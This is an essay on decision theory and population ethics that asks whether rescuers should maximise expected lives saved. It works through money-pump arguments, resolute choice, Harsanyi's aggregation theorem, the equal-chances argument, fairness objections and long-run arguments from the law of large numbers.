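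Continuity rules out this seemingly extreme attitude, but it allows rescuers who are almost as extreme. One such rescuer assigns utility 0 to saving nobody and utility M + n to saving n people, where M is some large number. The expected utility of a prospect is then M times the chance of saving anyone, plus the expected number saved. If M is a million, a difference of 0.001 in the chance of saving someone outweighs 999 expected lives. For any finite list of prospects, a large enough M gives the same ranking as the rescuer who breaks continuity. Continuity therefore allows every choice that a person following the discontinuous policy would make over a lifetime, even though it excludes the policy as a ranking of all possible prospects.

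### Money pumps

People who break an axiom might ask what is wrong with doing so, if each of their preferences seems reasonable. Gustafsson defends the axioms with *money-pump arguments*. In his example, a dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship. The candidate pays $20 for each exchange and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer. A money-pump argument aims to show that people with certain preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance which offers were coming.

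Gustafsson's pump for independence works on Buchak's rescuer without a dean. Suppose the rescuer's present plan will save 100 people for certain. The tide has a 0.11 chance of turning overnight. If it turns, the rescuer can switch in the morning to a plan that has a 10/11 chance of saving 150 people and otherwise saves nobody. Alternatively, the rescuer can commit this evening to a slower boat that will save 99 people for certain.

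If the tide turns, switching will score 150 × (10/11)², or about 124, against 100 for staying with the present plan. The rescuer can foresee this, so waiting until morning means accepting a 0.10 chance of saving 150, a 0.89 chance of saving 100 and a 0.01 chance of saving nobody, the same odds as the ambitious rescue. Waiting scores 98.51 and the slower boat scores 99, so the rescuer commits to the slower boat. But waiting and never switching would have saved 100 people, one more than the slower boat saves, whatever happens to the tide.

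The rescuer in this story prefers a 10/11 chance of saving 150 people to saving 100 for certain. Other people with Allais's preferences might be indifferent between these, and the argument would not apply to them. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, argues directly against the Allais pattern. We can adapt his idea to the rescuer with a fair coin toss. Heads gives the rescuer a 0.11 chance of saving 100 people, and tails gives the ambitious rescue. After the toss, the rescuer may exchange the 0.11 chance of saving 100 for a 0.10 chance of saving 149, or the ambitious rescue for saving 99 for certain. Buchak's rescuer makes the exchange either way, because it raises the risk-weighted value from 1.21 to 1.49 after heads and from 98.51 to 99 after tails.

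Before the toss, refusing both exchanges gives a 0.05 chance of saving 150 people, a 0.5 chance of saving 100 and a 0.45 chance of saving nobody. Making both gives the same chances of saving 149, 99 and nobody, respectively. By following two preferences, the rescuer has ended up with a dominated policy. Buchak cannot avoid this result by rejecting dominance because, as Gustafsson points out, she accepts it.

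A person could also break independence more mildly, by preferring X to Y but being indifferent between them once each is mixed with Z. Gustafsson extends the argument to this case by making X slightly worse, but not so much that the person stops preferring it to Y. The person now prefers the mixture containing Y to the one containing the worsened X, so the preference has reversed and the original money pump applies. This step needs completeness, transitivity and a weak dominance principle, which Gustafsson thinks even a risk-averse person should accept.

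For continuity, Gustafsson finds only "almost a money-pump argument". The rescuer whose first priority is the chance of saving anyone would give up a 0.999999 chance of saving 100 people to save 99 for certain. With a probability of 0.999999, one more person dies as a result, and we could bring that probability as close to 1 as we like. It never reaches 1, because in the remaining cases the exchange saves 99 people who would have died. Gustafsson finds it compelling that nobody should accept a fixed loss for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, but he concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one against certain losses. He also describes a rule that compares prospects by their chances of the worst outcome, then of the next worst, and so on. This rule satisfies the other three axioms and violates continuity, yet no sequence of offers can lead someone who follows it to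 a certain loss.

Someone might defend such preferences by saying that the difference between saving somebody and saving nobody is infinitely important, so that giving up one life, or even a million, to secure it would be trivial. This defence fails if payoffs are fixed, because the difference in value between saving nobody and saving one person is then one life. The objection relies on that assumption about payoffs, and the pump adds little to it.

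A simpler objection is that nobody is likely to face a situation with these particular tides and coin tosses. Gustafsson replies that if a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. This is a substantial assumption, because a critic could accept that Buchak's rescuer would do badly in the slow-boat case but deny that this makes the same rescuer's ordinary choices irrational.

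### Planning ahead and keeping to the plan

An agent who plans ahead can avoid the simplest money pumps. A candidate who knew how the dean's offers would end could refuse the first exchange. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that the payment comes first, as the price of avoiding the later exchanges. The slow boat case has this structure, and planning ahead causes the loss. In the evening, a short-sighted rescuer would have compared saving 99 people with saving 100, waited, and switched if the tide turned. This would not have lost a life in every case, but it would have given the rescuer a prospect they had ranked below saving 100 for certain.

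The more ambitious reply is *resolute choice*, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed. A resolute rescuer decides in the evening not to switch and keeps to that decision in the morning, whatever the tide has done. This saves 100 people for certain, which is the best available result by the rescuer's evening ranking. Buchak has argued that people who follow her theory can choose consistently over time in this way.

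Gustafsson asks how a resolute rescuer would keep to the plan. By morning the rescuer prefers to switch, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to act against what one prefers, all things considered. The plan was meant to avoid the ambitious rescue with its 0.89 chance of the tide not turning, but that is no longer one of the alternatives. If adopting the plan changes the preference, so that the rescuer no longer wants to switch, then the rescuer has avoided the loss by giving up the preferences being criticised. If adopting the plan makes switching impossible, then the rescuer had an option in the evening that the story did not include, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. The rescuer might instead care about keeping to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson also considers this irrational, and it contradicts our starting point that only the number of lives saved matters.

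The disagreement is about a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability: what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen. Buchak's rescuer has a reason to reject it. If the 0.89 chance of saving 100 people mattered in the evening as part of the whole prospect, it is unclear why it should stop mattering once the tide has turned. Someone who rejects independence because the common parts of two prospects can matter is unlikely to be persuaded by a principle on which they should ignore parts that can no longer occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Peter Hammond that people who don't maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or care about something besides consequences. The resolute rescuer does the second, by giving weight to what could have happened earlier.

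Still, resolute choice is uncomfortable when only lives matter. Suppose a second rescuer arrives in the morning, after the tide has turned, with the same risk function and no plan. The newcomer would take the 10/11 chance of saving 150 people, while the resolute rescuer would save 100 for certain. They have the same boats, odds and people to save, and differ only in what one of them was considering the night before. It is hard to see why that difference should matter to the people in the water. The argument for independence seems fairly strong here, although it depends on a premise that its main opponents have a principled reason to deny.

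### A rule that forbids only dominated options

Tarsney's alternative to the axioms is that an option is permissible if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it. This rule has the opposite problem from Buchak's theory, since it permits too many combinations of choices. Suppose a rescuer who can save 10 people for certain is offered a 0.5 chance of saving 30 instead. Neither option dominates the other, so the rule permits the exchange. After accepting, the rescuer is offered the chance to save 9 people for certain in place of the gamble. Again neither option dominates, because the gamble has the better chance of saving 30 people and the certain rescue has the better chance of saving at least 9. The rule therefore permits the rescuer to make both exchanges and save 9 people instead of the original 10.

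No single utility function permits both exchanges. With u(0) = 0, the first requires 0.5u(30) to be at least u(10), and the second requires u(9) to be at least 0.5u(30). Together they imply that u(9) is at least u(10), which is impossible if saving more people is always better. Gustafsson uses a sequence of this form to defend completeness, which the rule violates by leaving the gamble unranked against both 10 and 9.

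The rule permits the loss but does not require it, and foresight offers an easy way out. A cautious rescuer could refuse the first exchange on the grounds that it might lead to 9 and cannot lead to anything that dominates 10. Gustafsson shows that this kind of caution can itself be exploited. Translated into lives, his example concerns a rescuer who can save 10 people for certain and knows that up to four offers will come, in this order:

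1. Save 9 people for certain.
2. Save 8 people for certain.
3. Take a 0.5 chance of saving 30.
4. Take a 0.5 chance of saving 29.

Accepting any offer ends the sequence, and refusing all four saves the original 10. We can work backwards. At the fourth offer, the rule permits the rescuer either to accept or to keep the 10. Refusing the third offer, a 0.5 chance of saving 30, might therefore lead to a 0.5 chance of saving 29, which is worse, and cannot lead to anything that dominates the third offer. A cautious rescuer therefore accepts the third offer. This means that the choice at the second offer is between saving 8 for certain and a 0.5 chance of saving 30, and the rule permits either. Refusing the first offer, which saves 9 for certain, might then lead to saving only 8 and cannot lead to anything that dominates saving 9. The cautious rescuer therefore accepts the first offer and saves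 9 people, although refusing all four offers would have saved 10.

Applying the rule to whole plans prevents the loss, provided that the rescuer keeps to the plan. There are five plans in this example. Refusing everything dominates accepting either of the first two offers, and waiting for the third offer dominates waiting for the fourth. A rule that forbids dominated plans therefore leaves two: saving 10 people for certain, and taking a 0.5 chance of saving 30. In the simpler case with two exchanges, the rule also forbids making both.

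Keeping to the plan is easier than it was for Buchak's rescuer. Someone who has given up saving 10 people for the gamble, and is then offered the chance to save 9, never has to act against a preference, because the rule doesn't rank the gamble against saving 9. The plan only has to settle a choice that the rule leaves open. Gustafsson objects that even this gives the past too much influence. A rescuer who held the gamble from the start may exchange it for saving 9, so it is hard to say why a rescuer who once could have saved 10 may not, when that option is no longer available to either of them. The objection has some force against treating the plan as a strict requirement, but the rescuer can still follow it as advice without choosing anything the rule ranks as worse.

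The repair also works only for offers that the rescuer foresees. If the offer of 9 comes as a surprise, the rescuer had no plan covering both exchanges, and the rule permits each one. Gustafsson would not call that irrational, since his arguments require people to know in advance which offers are coming, but the result is still worse for the people at risk. A rescuer with a fixed utility function can avoid it without foresight or memory. Tarsney can reply that uncertainty about the rest of the world may make the gamble dominate the certain rescues, so that the rule would forbid exchanging it for 9, but this reply relies on that uncertainty as well as the rule.

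### Consistent rescuers who still disagree

An expected-utility maximiser avoids all these losses because of independence, whatever the shape of the utility function. In the story of the tide, the difference in expected utility between planning to switch and planning not to is 0.11 times the difference between switching and not switching in the morning. The two differences have the same sign, so the evening and morning preferences always agree. The risk-neutral and square-root rescuers both wait, and switch if the tide turns. For the square-root rescuer, switching has an expected utility of about 11.1, against 10 for not switching. The rescuer with utility 1 − exp(−n) waits and does not switch, and none of the three gives up a life for the slower boat.

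Critics have also looked for sequences of choices that leave expected-utility maximisers worse off. Suppose each offer in an infinite series adds one life to the number saved, but anyone who accepts them all ends up saving one person fewer than at the start. Each offer seems worth accepting, so perhaps money-pump arguments count against maximising expected utility too. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require accepting every offer. If it did, a rescuer who looked ahead would see at the first offer that accepting leads to the loss, and would refuse. Cautious, bold and risk-neutral rescuers can all use this reply equally well, too.

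An online essay, *Money pumping*, proves that for preferences that satisfy the other axioms, immunity to a certain kind of money pump is equivalent to independence. Every increasing utility function gives a ranking that satisfies independence, so immunity gives no reason to prefer one such function over another. A rescuer who takes the certain hundred on the first day and the 0.11 chance of saving 100 on the second gives up four expected lives each time, but no sequence of offers can turn those choices into a certain loss. If the coherence arguments succeed, they show that this rescuer should have some utility function, which the rescuer already has, but they give no reason for that function to be linear in lives saved.

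## Deriving expected lives saved from each person's chances

A rescuer can choose consistently and still have a utility function that is curved in lives saved. The arguments for consistency use only the probabilities of saving different numbers of people. Harsanyi also considered each person's chance of being saved, which is enough to make utility linear in lives saved. His proof assumes independence and continuity, but a related argument uses neither.

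### Harsanyi's theorem

Take a fixed population of N people. Suppose that what is better or worse for each of them satisfies the expected utility axioms, so that each person has a utility function. Suppose also that the overall ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms and respects *ex ante* Pareto. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the overall utility function is then a weighted sum of the individual ones:

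U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_N u_N.

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that Harsanyi used an "indifference" version of Pareto, under which two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. This gives a weighted sum but allows some of the weights to be zero or negative. Harsanyi suggested adding a stronger version, under which a prospect is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else. This makes every weight positive, and the weights are also equal if nobody's survival matters more than anyone else's.

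In a rescue, each person either survives or dies. If we give surviving a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0, a person's expected utility is their chance of survival. If we weight each person equally, overall expected utility is the sum of these chances, which is the expected number of lives saved. An even chance of saving three people gives each of them a 0.5 chance, for a total of 1.5, while saving one person for certain gives a total of 1.

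Two people are enough to see why the theorem holds. Suppose Ann and Bob are in the water and a rescuer tosses a fair coin. On one plan, both survive if it lands heads and neither survives if it lands tails. On the other, Ann survives on heads and Bob on tails. Each person has a 0.5 chance either way, so Pareto implies that the plans are equally good. If the overall ranking has a utility function, with saving nobody at 0, then

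0.5U(both) = 0.5U(Ann) + 0.5U(Bob).

Saving both people therefore has twice the utility of saving one. For the square-root rescuer it has only √2 (about 1.41) times the utility, so they prefer the plan that is certain to save somebody.

The same reasoning works for larger numbers. Suppose n − 1 people are already safe and two more are in the water. Saving both on heads and neither on tails gives an even chance of n + 1 or n − 1 survivors. Saving one on heads and the other on tails gives n survivors either way. Each person has the same chance of survival under both plans, so n survivors for certain must be as good as an even chance of n − 1 or n + 1. We saw earlier that this premise about even bets, together with the axioms, makes utility linear in lives saved. A cautious rescuer could still reject the premise, but would now have to explain why a plan that is no worse for anybody is worse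 overall.

The argument uses independence when it moves from even bets to other odds. Harsanyi assumes that the overall ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, which provides the utility function in the equation above. Without this assumption, as we saw, a follower of Buchak could accept all these even bets and still value a 0.1 chance of saving ten people at only half a life.

But Pareto can rule out this valuation directly. Suppose one plan has a 0.1 chance of saving all ten people, and another saves exactly one of them, chosen by lot. Each person has a 0.1 chance of survival under both plans, so by Pareto the plans are equally good. The second plan is certain to save one life, so a 0.1 chance of saving ten must also be worth one life.

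### Giving everyone an equal chance

We can turn this comparison into a general argument for expected lives saved. Suppose option A has a probability p of saving a fixed group of k people, out of N who are at risk, and option B has a probability q of saving a fixed group of m. Otherwise, each option saves nobody. The argument has six premises:

1. The same N people are at risk whichever option we choose, and a higher chance of survival is better for each of them.
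2. Outcomes that save the same number of people are equally good.
3. Prospects that give the same probabilities to equally good outcomes are themselves equally good.
4. *Ex ante* Pareto holds. If everyone has the same chance of survival under two prospects, the prospects are equally good, and if everyone has a higher chance under one of them, that one is better.
5. "Better than" and "as good as" are transitive.
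6. The ranking includes prospects in which a lottery decides who belongs to the group.

Let A* be an option like A, except that a fair lottery first chooses which k of the N people belong to the group. A* has the same probability as A of saving k people, so premises 2 and 3 imply that the two are equally good. The same holds for B and B*, in which the lottery chooses m people. Each person's chance of survival is pk/N under A* and qm/N under B*. If pk is greater than qm, A* is better for everyone, so by Pareto it is better overall. By transitivity, A is better than B.

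Suppose the one person and the three in the original choice of rescues are different people, so four are at risk. Saving one person for certain is as good as saving one of the four chosen by lot, which gives each of the four a 0.25 chance of being saved. A 0.5 chance of saving three is as good as the same chance of saving three chosen by lot, which gives each of the four a chance of 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375. The gamble is therefore better, because it corresponds to a higher chance for everyone. The lotteries are only steps in the comparison, so nobody needs to draw lots in the actual rescue.

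The argument also extends to prospects with more than two possible outcomes. Once a lottery decides who survives, each person's chance is the expected number of survivors divided by N. It therefore gives a verdict on all the earlier choices:

| Fewer expected lives | More expected lives | People at risk | Each person's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 3 at 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 against 0.375 |
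| 10 at 0.51 | 1,000 at 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.0051 against 0.5 |
| 1,001 at 0.01 | 1,000 for certain | 1,001 | 0.01 against 0.999 |
| 100 for certain | Allais's riskier rescue | 150 | 0.667 against 0.693 |

Adding people who will die either way lowers the chance of survival under both options by the same proportion, so the ranking of the options does not depend on how widely we define the group at risk.

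The square-root rescuer, Buchak's rescuer and the rescuer whose first priority is to save somebody all rank prospects transitively. They also accept premises 2 and 3, because they care only about the probability of saving each number of people. They must therefore reject Pareto. With four people at risk, all three would rather draw lots to save one person for certain than give everyone a 0.375 chance. The four people's own attitudes to risk can't justify this choice, because when the only possible outcomes are survival and death, even a risk-averse person prefers a higher chance of survival, on both Buchak's theory and the orthodox one.

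Premise 3 implies neither independence nor continuity. Buchak's theory satisfies the premise but violates independence, and the rescuer whose first priority is to save somebody satisfies it but violates continuity. The premise only lets us replace an outcome in a prospect with an equally good outcome. The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem replaces an outcome with a gamble, which requires much more. Both axioms hold for the final ranking, but only because ranking by expected lives saved satisfies them.

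### A theorem without the expected utility axioms

The equal-chances argument is a special case of a theorem that McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas prove in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (2020). Their theorem applies to any kind of welfare, not only to survival. It begins with a single ranking of how good different prospects are for a person, the same ranking for everyone. This ranking can violate independence and continuity, and it can also leave some prospects unranked. Three axioms connect it to the overall ranking:

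- *Anteriority*: if each person faces the same prospect under two options, the options are equally good.
- *Reduction to Prospects*: if everyone is certain to fare equally well under each of two options, the options rank as they do for any one person.
- *Two-Stage Anonymity*: if an option leads to L with some probability and to M otherwise, exchanging people's places within L makes it neither better nor worse.

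For any individual ranking, exactly one overall ranking satisfies all three axioms. To compare two options, we take the average of the prospects people face under each. This average is the prospect of someone who has an equal chance of being any member of the population. The option whose average is better according to the individual ranking is better overall.

The proof first uses a lottery to assign people at random to the places in an option, which makes no difference to its value by Two-Stage Anonymity. Everyone now faces the average prospect. By Anteriority, the option is as good as one in which everyone faces that prospect and shares the same fate, and Reduction to Prospects then ranks it. In the rescue, saving one of four people for certain is therefore as good as a 0.25 chance of saving all four, and an even chance of saving three is as good as a 0.375 chance of saving all four. Stochastic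 dominance ranks the 0.375 chance higher, so the proof doesn't need the strict half of Pareto. The cautious rescuer must instead deny that saving one of the four by lot is as good as a 0.25 chance of saving everyone.

If the individual ranking satisfies expected utility theory, the overall ranking orders options by their expected total of individual utility. McCarthy and colleagues reach Harsanyi's conclusion from weaker premises because they derive strong Pareto and the expected utility axioms for the overall ranking, both of which Harsanyi had to assume.

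The individual ranking matters much more when people have more than two possible welfare levels. McCarthy and colleagues give an example with four people and a rank-dependent theory of the same form as Buchak's, using r(p) = p². Welfare levels of (1, 1, 1, 1) score 1 and levels of (5, 0, 1, 1) score about 0.81, so the equal distribution is better. But (5, 0, 0, 0) scores about 0.31 and (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.25, so the more unequal distribution is better. This is the Allais pattern with people in place of probabilities, and no sum of individual utilities can produce it.

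The equal-chances argument therefore justifies risk-neutrality about the number of people saved, but not about every total we might care about. Suppose one treatment would give a patient ten more years of life for certain, and another would give the same patient an even chance of thirty. With only one patient, the theorem ranks the treatments by which is better for that patient, and that may be the certain ten years. Assuming expected utility theory for individuals would not justify risk-neutrality about years of life either. McCarthy and colleagues summarise an objection by Amartya Sen and John Weymark, who argued that Harsanyi gave no reason to think that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures amounts of welfare as classical utilitarians understand them. The objection does not affect the rescues, because each person has only two possible outcomes, and all that matters is which of them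 is better.

Independence can also follow from Pareto. Suppose Ann faces either P or P′, while Bob faces Q in both cases. Under a full version of Pareto, the overall ranking follows Ann's. Under the theorem, it follows the average prospect, an even mixture of Q with either P or P′. Mixing P and P′ with Q therefore can't reverse their order, and this is independence for even mixtures. The same argument with larger populations covers other proportions. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, given their three axioms, this form of Pareto is equivalent to independence for mixtures in rational proportions. A follower of Buchak who applies her theory to individual welfare must therefore give up either full Pareto or one of the three axioms. The companion paper, *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), instead keeps independence but drops continuity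 and completeness from Harsanyi's original theorem.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Harsanyi's version covers only fixed populations. When McCarthy and colleagues let options differ in who will ever exist, they have to add a condition called Omega Independence, which requires that two individual prospects keep their order when each is mixed with the same chance of never existing. A limited form of independence is therefore needed for choices that affect who exists, but not for rescuing people who already exist.

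### Fairness, inequality and losing everyone at once

McCarthy and colleagues use three options to separate their view from the main forms of egalitarianism. In terms of Ann, Bob and a coin toss, they are:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Chance for Ann | Chance for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both survive | Neither survives | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lot | Ann survives | Bob survives | 0.5 | 0.5 |
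| Ann's boat | Ann survives | Ann survives | 1 | 0 |

The expected number of survivors is one in each case, and the equal-chances argument treats all three options as equally good.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the lot is better than Ann's boat because it is fairer. Both are certain to save one person, but only the lot gives Bob a chance. This is an objection to premise 3, not to Pareto. It also conflicts with independence, which implies that if saving Ann is as good as saving Bob, a coin toss between them is as good as simply saving Ann. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, defended the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, as "absolutely compelling" for serious policy decisions. That seems too strong, since many people would want to draw lots for a single place in a lifeboat.

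If fairness matters, though, the value of an outcome depends on more than the number of people saved, and the payoffs are no longer the ones we fixed at the start. Diamond's concern for spreading chances around also gives little support to the certain rescue, which in the original choice saves one person for sure and gives the other three no chance, while the gamble gives three people an even chance each. If we could draw lots before either rescue, everyone's chances would be equal within each option but better under the gamble, so Pareto would favour the gamble without premise 3. Fairness could favour the certain rescue if we could choose its one survivor by lot but the gamble could reach only three particular people, because the fourth would then have no chance under the gamble. Even then, we would be choosing the certain rescue out of fairness to the fourth person, not because we were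 averse to risk.

Other egalitarians care about inequality after the event, a concern the economist Roger Myerson discussed in 1981. They prefer the shared fate to the lot, because with the lot one person always lives and the other dies. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, note that such a view can conflict with Pareto, since its defenders may prefer guaranteed equality even when the alternative is slightly better for everyone. Suppose the alternative to the shared fate is a plan with a 0.98 chance of saving one of the two by lot and a 0.02 chance of saving both. The plan raises each person's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.51, but it almost always ends with one survivor and one death.

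An egalitarian who rejects the plan gives saving one of two people less than half the utility of saving both. They are therefore more willing to take risks than a risk-neutral rescuer, and would sometimes accept fewer expected survivors so that both people share the same fate. Equality probably also has little value here, because it would often mean that both people drown. *Prioritarianism*, a different concern for the worse off, gives more weight to benefits that go to people with less. It creates no conflict in the rescue cases if we add up the weighted benefits after the event, because each person saved gains the same thing from the same starting point.

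The cautious rescuer has the opposite preference, favouring the lot because the shared fate carries a 0.5 chance of losing everyone. This is a natural reaction, and it might explain why the certain rescue seemed attractive. But suppose the shared fate instead gave a 0.51 chance of saving both. Ann and Bob would then each have a better chance than with the lot, but a rescuer sufficiently averse to losing everyone would still draw lots. The rescuer could not justify this to Ann or Bob by pointing to anything either of them stood to gain.

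Losing everyone can destroy more than the individual lives. A village's language might die with it, or a couple's children elsewhere might lose both parents. These further losses are good reasons to avoid a shared fate, but a count of lives leaves them out. If we include them in the payoffs, we can be risk-neutral and still prefer the lot. The cautious rescuer must hold that losing two people together is worse than two separate losses, even when only the number of lives matters.

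A critic could reply that the chances in the Pareto principle are not benefits. Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious whether a lottery can be "good for" someone, since people gain nothing from how their lives might have turned out. They find Pareto more compelling for outcomes than for prospects. If Ann drowns, it is little consolation to have had a 0.51 chance of surviving instead of 0.5. The critic can therefore agree that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone, but deny that the same holds for prospects.

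The rescuer has to act before anyone knows who will live, when all they can offer Ann or Bob is a higher chance of survival. A rescuer who acts on behalf of each person therefore has a strong reason to accept Pareto, even though the critic is right that nobody ends up possessing a chance. Someone who thinks only the final outcomes matter can resist Pareto, but they still need a reason for caution, because the value of each outcome is just the number of lives saved (zero, one or two).

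The principle also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. If Ann and Bob disagree about the coin, a plan could look better to each of them only because one of them is mistaken. McCarthy and colleagues cite several proofs that strong Pareto and expected utility theory are compatible only if everyone's probabilities are identical. One well-known response is to choose a single representation of the uncertainty before ranking options for the group, and their theorems still apply if we do.

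Pareto leads to more serious trouble when there is no upper limit on the population. Tarsney and colleagues describe a case in which groups of one, two, four, eight and so on come into existence in turn, with a 1/3 chance after each group that no more will follow. In one option, everyone in the last group has a life worth −1 and everyone before them has a life worth +1. The last group always has one more person than all the earlier groups combined, so the total is certain to be −1. The other option reverses the values, so its total is certain to be +1. Yet anyone who comes to exist has a 2/3 chance of a good life in the first option and only a 1/3 chance in the second. By Pareto, the first option is therefore better, even though its total is certain to be worse. This can't happen in the equal-chances argument, where N is finite and the chances always add up to the expected number of survivors,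 but that argument therefore covers only prospects with a limit on how many people they could save.

Small exceptions to Pareto would weaken Harsanyi's conclusion less. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if overall preferences have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function and violate Pareto only to a limited extent, that function is still approximately a weighted sum of individual utilities. This result can't be used against the rescuer with utility 1 − exp(−n), whose violation is large. That rescuer would give 1,000 people a chance of about 1 in 200 each when they could all have had an even chance.

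### Rankings that leave options unranked

Tarsney's rule forbids only stochastically dominated options, so it allows a rescuer to choose either the certain rescue or the gamble. One could defend this by saying that the two prospects are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Tarsney and colleagues argue against such incomparability, starting with outcomes.

Suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable, and remain so if we improve the artist's life slightly. Two people's lives depend on a coin toss. In the first lottery, the coin determines which of them becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In the second, both become artists on heads and both become bankers on tails, and the first person's life as an artist is slightly better than in the first lottery. The second lottery is better for the first person and just as good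 for the other, so a weak form of *ex ante* Pareto implies that it is better. But since the two lives are incomparable, each possible outcome of the second lottery is plausibly incomparable with each possible outcome of the first. If so, the Pareto verdict conflicts with *Negative Dominance*, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of it is better than some possible outcome of the other.

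Their version of Pareto is weak because it applies only when each person has the same chance of existing under both lotteries, and it compares a person's prospects only by stochastic dominance. It therefore assumes almost nothing about attitudes to risk. Tarsney and colleagues think that the best option for people who believe in incomparable lives is to reject Negative Dominance. Such people could say that the overall value of an outcome only summarises how individuals fare, so a principle based only on overall value can leave out something that matters to each person. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that Negative Dominance also conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete.

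All outcomes in the rescue cases are comparable, because we can always count the survivors. A second result is therefore more relevant to these cases. Without using Negative Dominance, Tarsney and colleagues prove that if all outcomes are comparable, then so are all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. Their proof uses weak Pareto, stochastic dominance, transitivity and the assumption that any sufficiently large group of people could provide an outcome exactly as good as a given one.

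The original two rescues illustrate the proof. Suppose Ann survives whether a coin lands heads or tails. Saving Beth instead of Ann on tails doesn't change the number of survivors, so the new prospect is equally good. Ann and Beth now each have a 0.5 chance of survival. Next, move Beth's survival from tails to heads, so that both survive on heads and neither on tails. Each still has a 0.5 chance, so by Pareto this prospect is equally good too. Saving one person for certain is therefore as good as an even chance of saving two, and an even chance of saving three dominates an even chance of saving two. Stochastic dominance alone could not rank the original rescues, but together with Pareto it ranks the gamble above the certain rescue.

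Tarsney could still defend the rule by distinguishing what is better from what is permissible. The theorem shows that the gamble is better, and the rule is only that a rescuer may choose either option. But the rule would then also permit a rescuer to save one person for certain, chosen by lot from four, when another available plan would raise each person's chance of survival from 0.25 to 0.375.

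## Arguments from the long run

An older defence of maximising expected value appeals to long-run results rather than to the chances of particular people. Rescuers who always take the option with the higher expected value will almost certainly save more people in the long run than rescuers who play safe. Most people find this persuasive for a large number of similar choices, but it is hard to explain why it should matter to someone making only one such choice.

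### A hundred outbreaks

Zhao imagines a disease that has infected 1,000 people in a city. A bold response has an even chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves nobody. A safe response saves exactly 400. The expected values are 500 and 400, but many people would prefer the safe response. Now suppose that 100 cities have the same outbreak, that success in one city has no bearing on success in another, and that every city must follow the same policy. The safe policy saves 40,000 people. The bold policy saves 50,000 on average, and it saves fewer than the safe policy only if it succeeds in fewer than 40 cities.

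The *law of large numbers* explains why that is unlikely. Let X₁, X₂, … be independent payoffs with the same probabilities and an expected value of μ. For any margin ε above zero, however small,

P(|(X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n − μ| ≥ ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

If the payoffs have a finite variance σ², the weak law follows from Chebyshev's inequality. The average of n payoffs has variance σ²/n, so the chance that it differs from μ by ε or more is at most σ²/(nε²). For the bold response, σ is 500 lives, so the chance that the average number saved per city differs from 500 by 100 or more is at most 25/n. By the strong law, the average also converges to μ with probability 1 in an infinite sequence.

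The simple long-run argument goes straight from this law to the single case. The bold response does better in the long run, so we should choose it now. But the law concerns the average number saved per city, and the total behaves differently:

| Outbreaks | Chance that the bold policy saves fewer | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 400 lives |
| 10 | 0.17 | 4,000 lives |
| 100 | 0.018 | 40,000 lives |
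| 1,000 | about 1 in 10 billion | 400,000 lives |

Zhao's figure of 2.8 per cent for 100 outbreaks includes the 1.1 per cent chance of exactly 40 successes, when the two policies tie. The chance that the bold policy does strictly worse is about 1.8 per cent.

A risk-averse person can accept every number in the table and still not be persuaded. Such a person gives bad results more weight than their size and probability alone would justify, and as the series gets longer, the worst results get worse as well as rarer. Zhao points out that telling this person the bad results are improbable begs the question. Extending the series to infinity does not help much. Nobody faces an infinite series, and even in one, a probability of 1 is not certainty, since a fair coin could land tails for ever. Another problem is that many important decisions come only once.

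### Zhao's argument from whole series

Zhao's own argument avoids these problems by asking which series of choices a risk-averse person would prefer, and by allowing every choice in the series to be different. Let A₁, …, Aₙ and B₁, …, Bₙ be two series of prospects. Zhao holds that anyone who is not extraordinarily risk-averse will prefer the whole of the first series to the whole of the second if four conditions hold:

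1. The series are long enough.
2. The prospects are independent of one another.
3. The series are "well-behaved".
4. Each Aᵢ has a higher expected value than the corresponding Bᵢ.

The second condition excludes cases where all 100 cities have the same disease and the bold response is the same untested drug, because the drug may work everywhere or nowhere. The bold policy then has an even chance of saving 100,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, which is the original gamble with the numbers of people multiplied by 100. Similarly, Zhao does not extend the argument to uncertainty about which moral theory is true, because the true theory will be the same on every occasion.

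The third condition excludes series in which one decision outweighs all the others. Suppose that, besides the 100 outbreaks, the square-root rescuer faces one choice between an even chance of saving a million people and saving 400,000 for certain. Being bold every time gives an expected utility of about 624, and being safe every time gives about 663. The best of the simple plans is to be bold in the 100 cities and safe in the large case, which gives about 671. Zhao's principle compares choosing the option with the higher expected value at every step with choosing the lower one at every step, so it does not by itself rule out this mixed plan.

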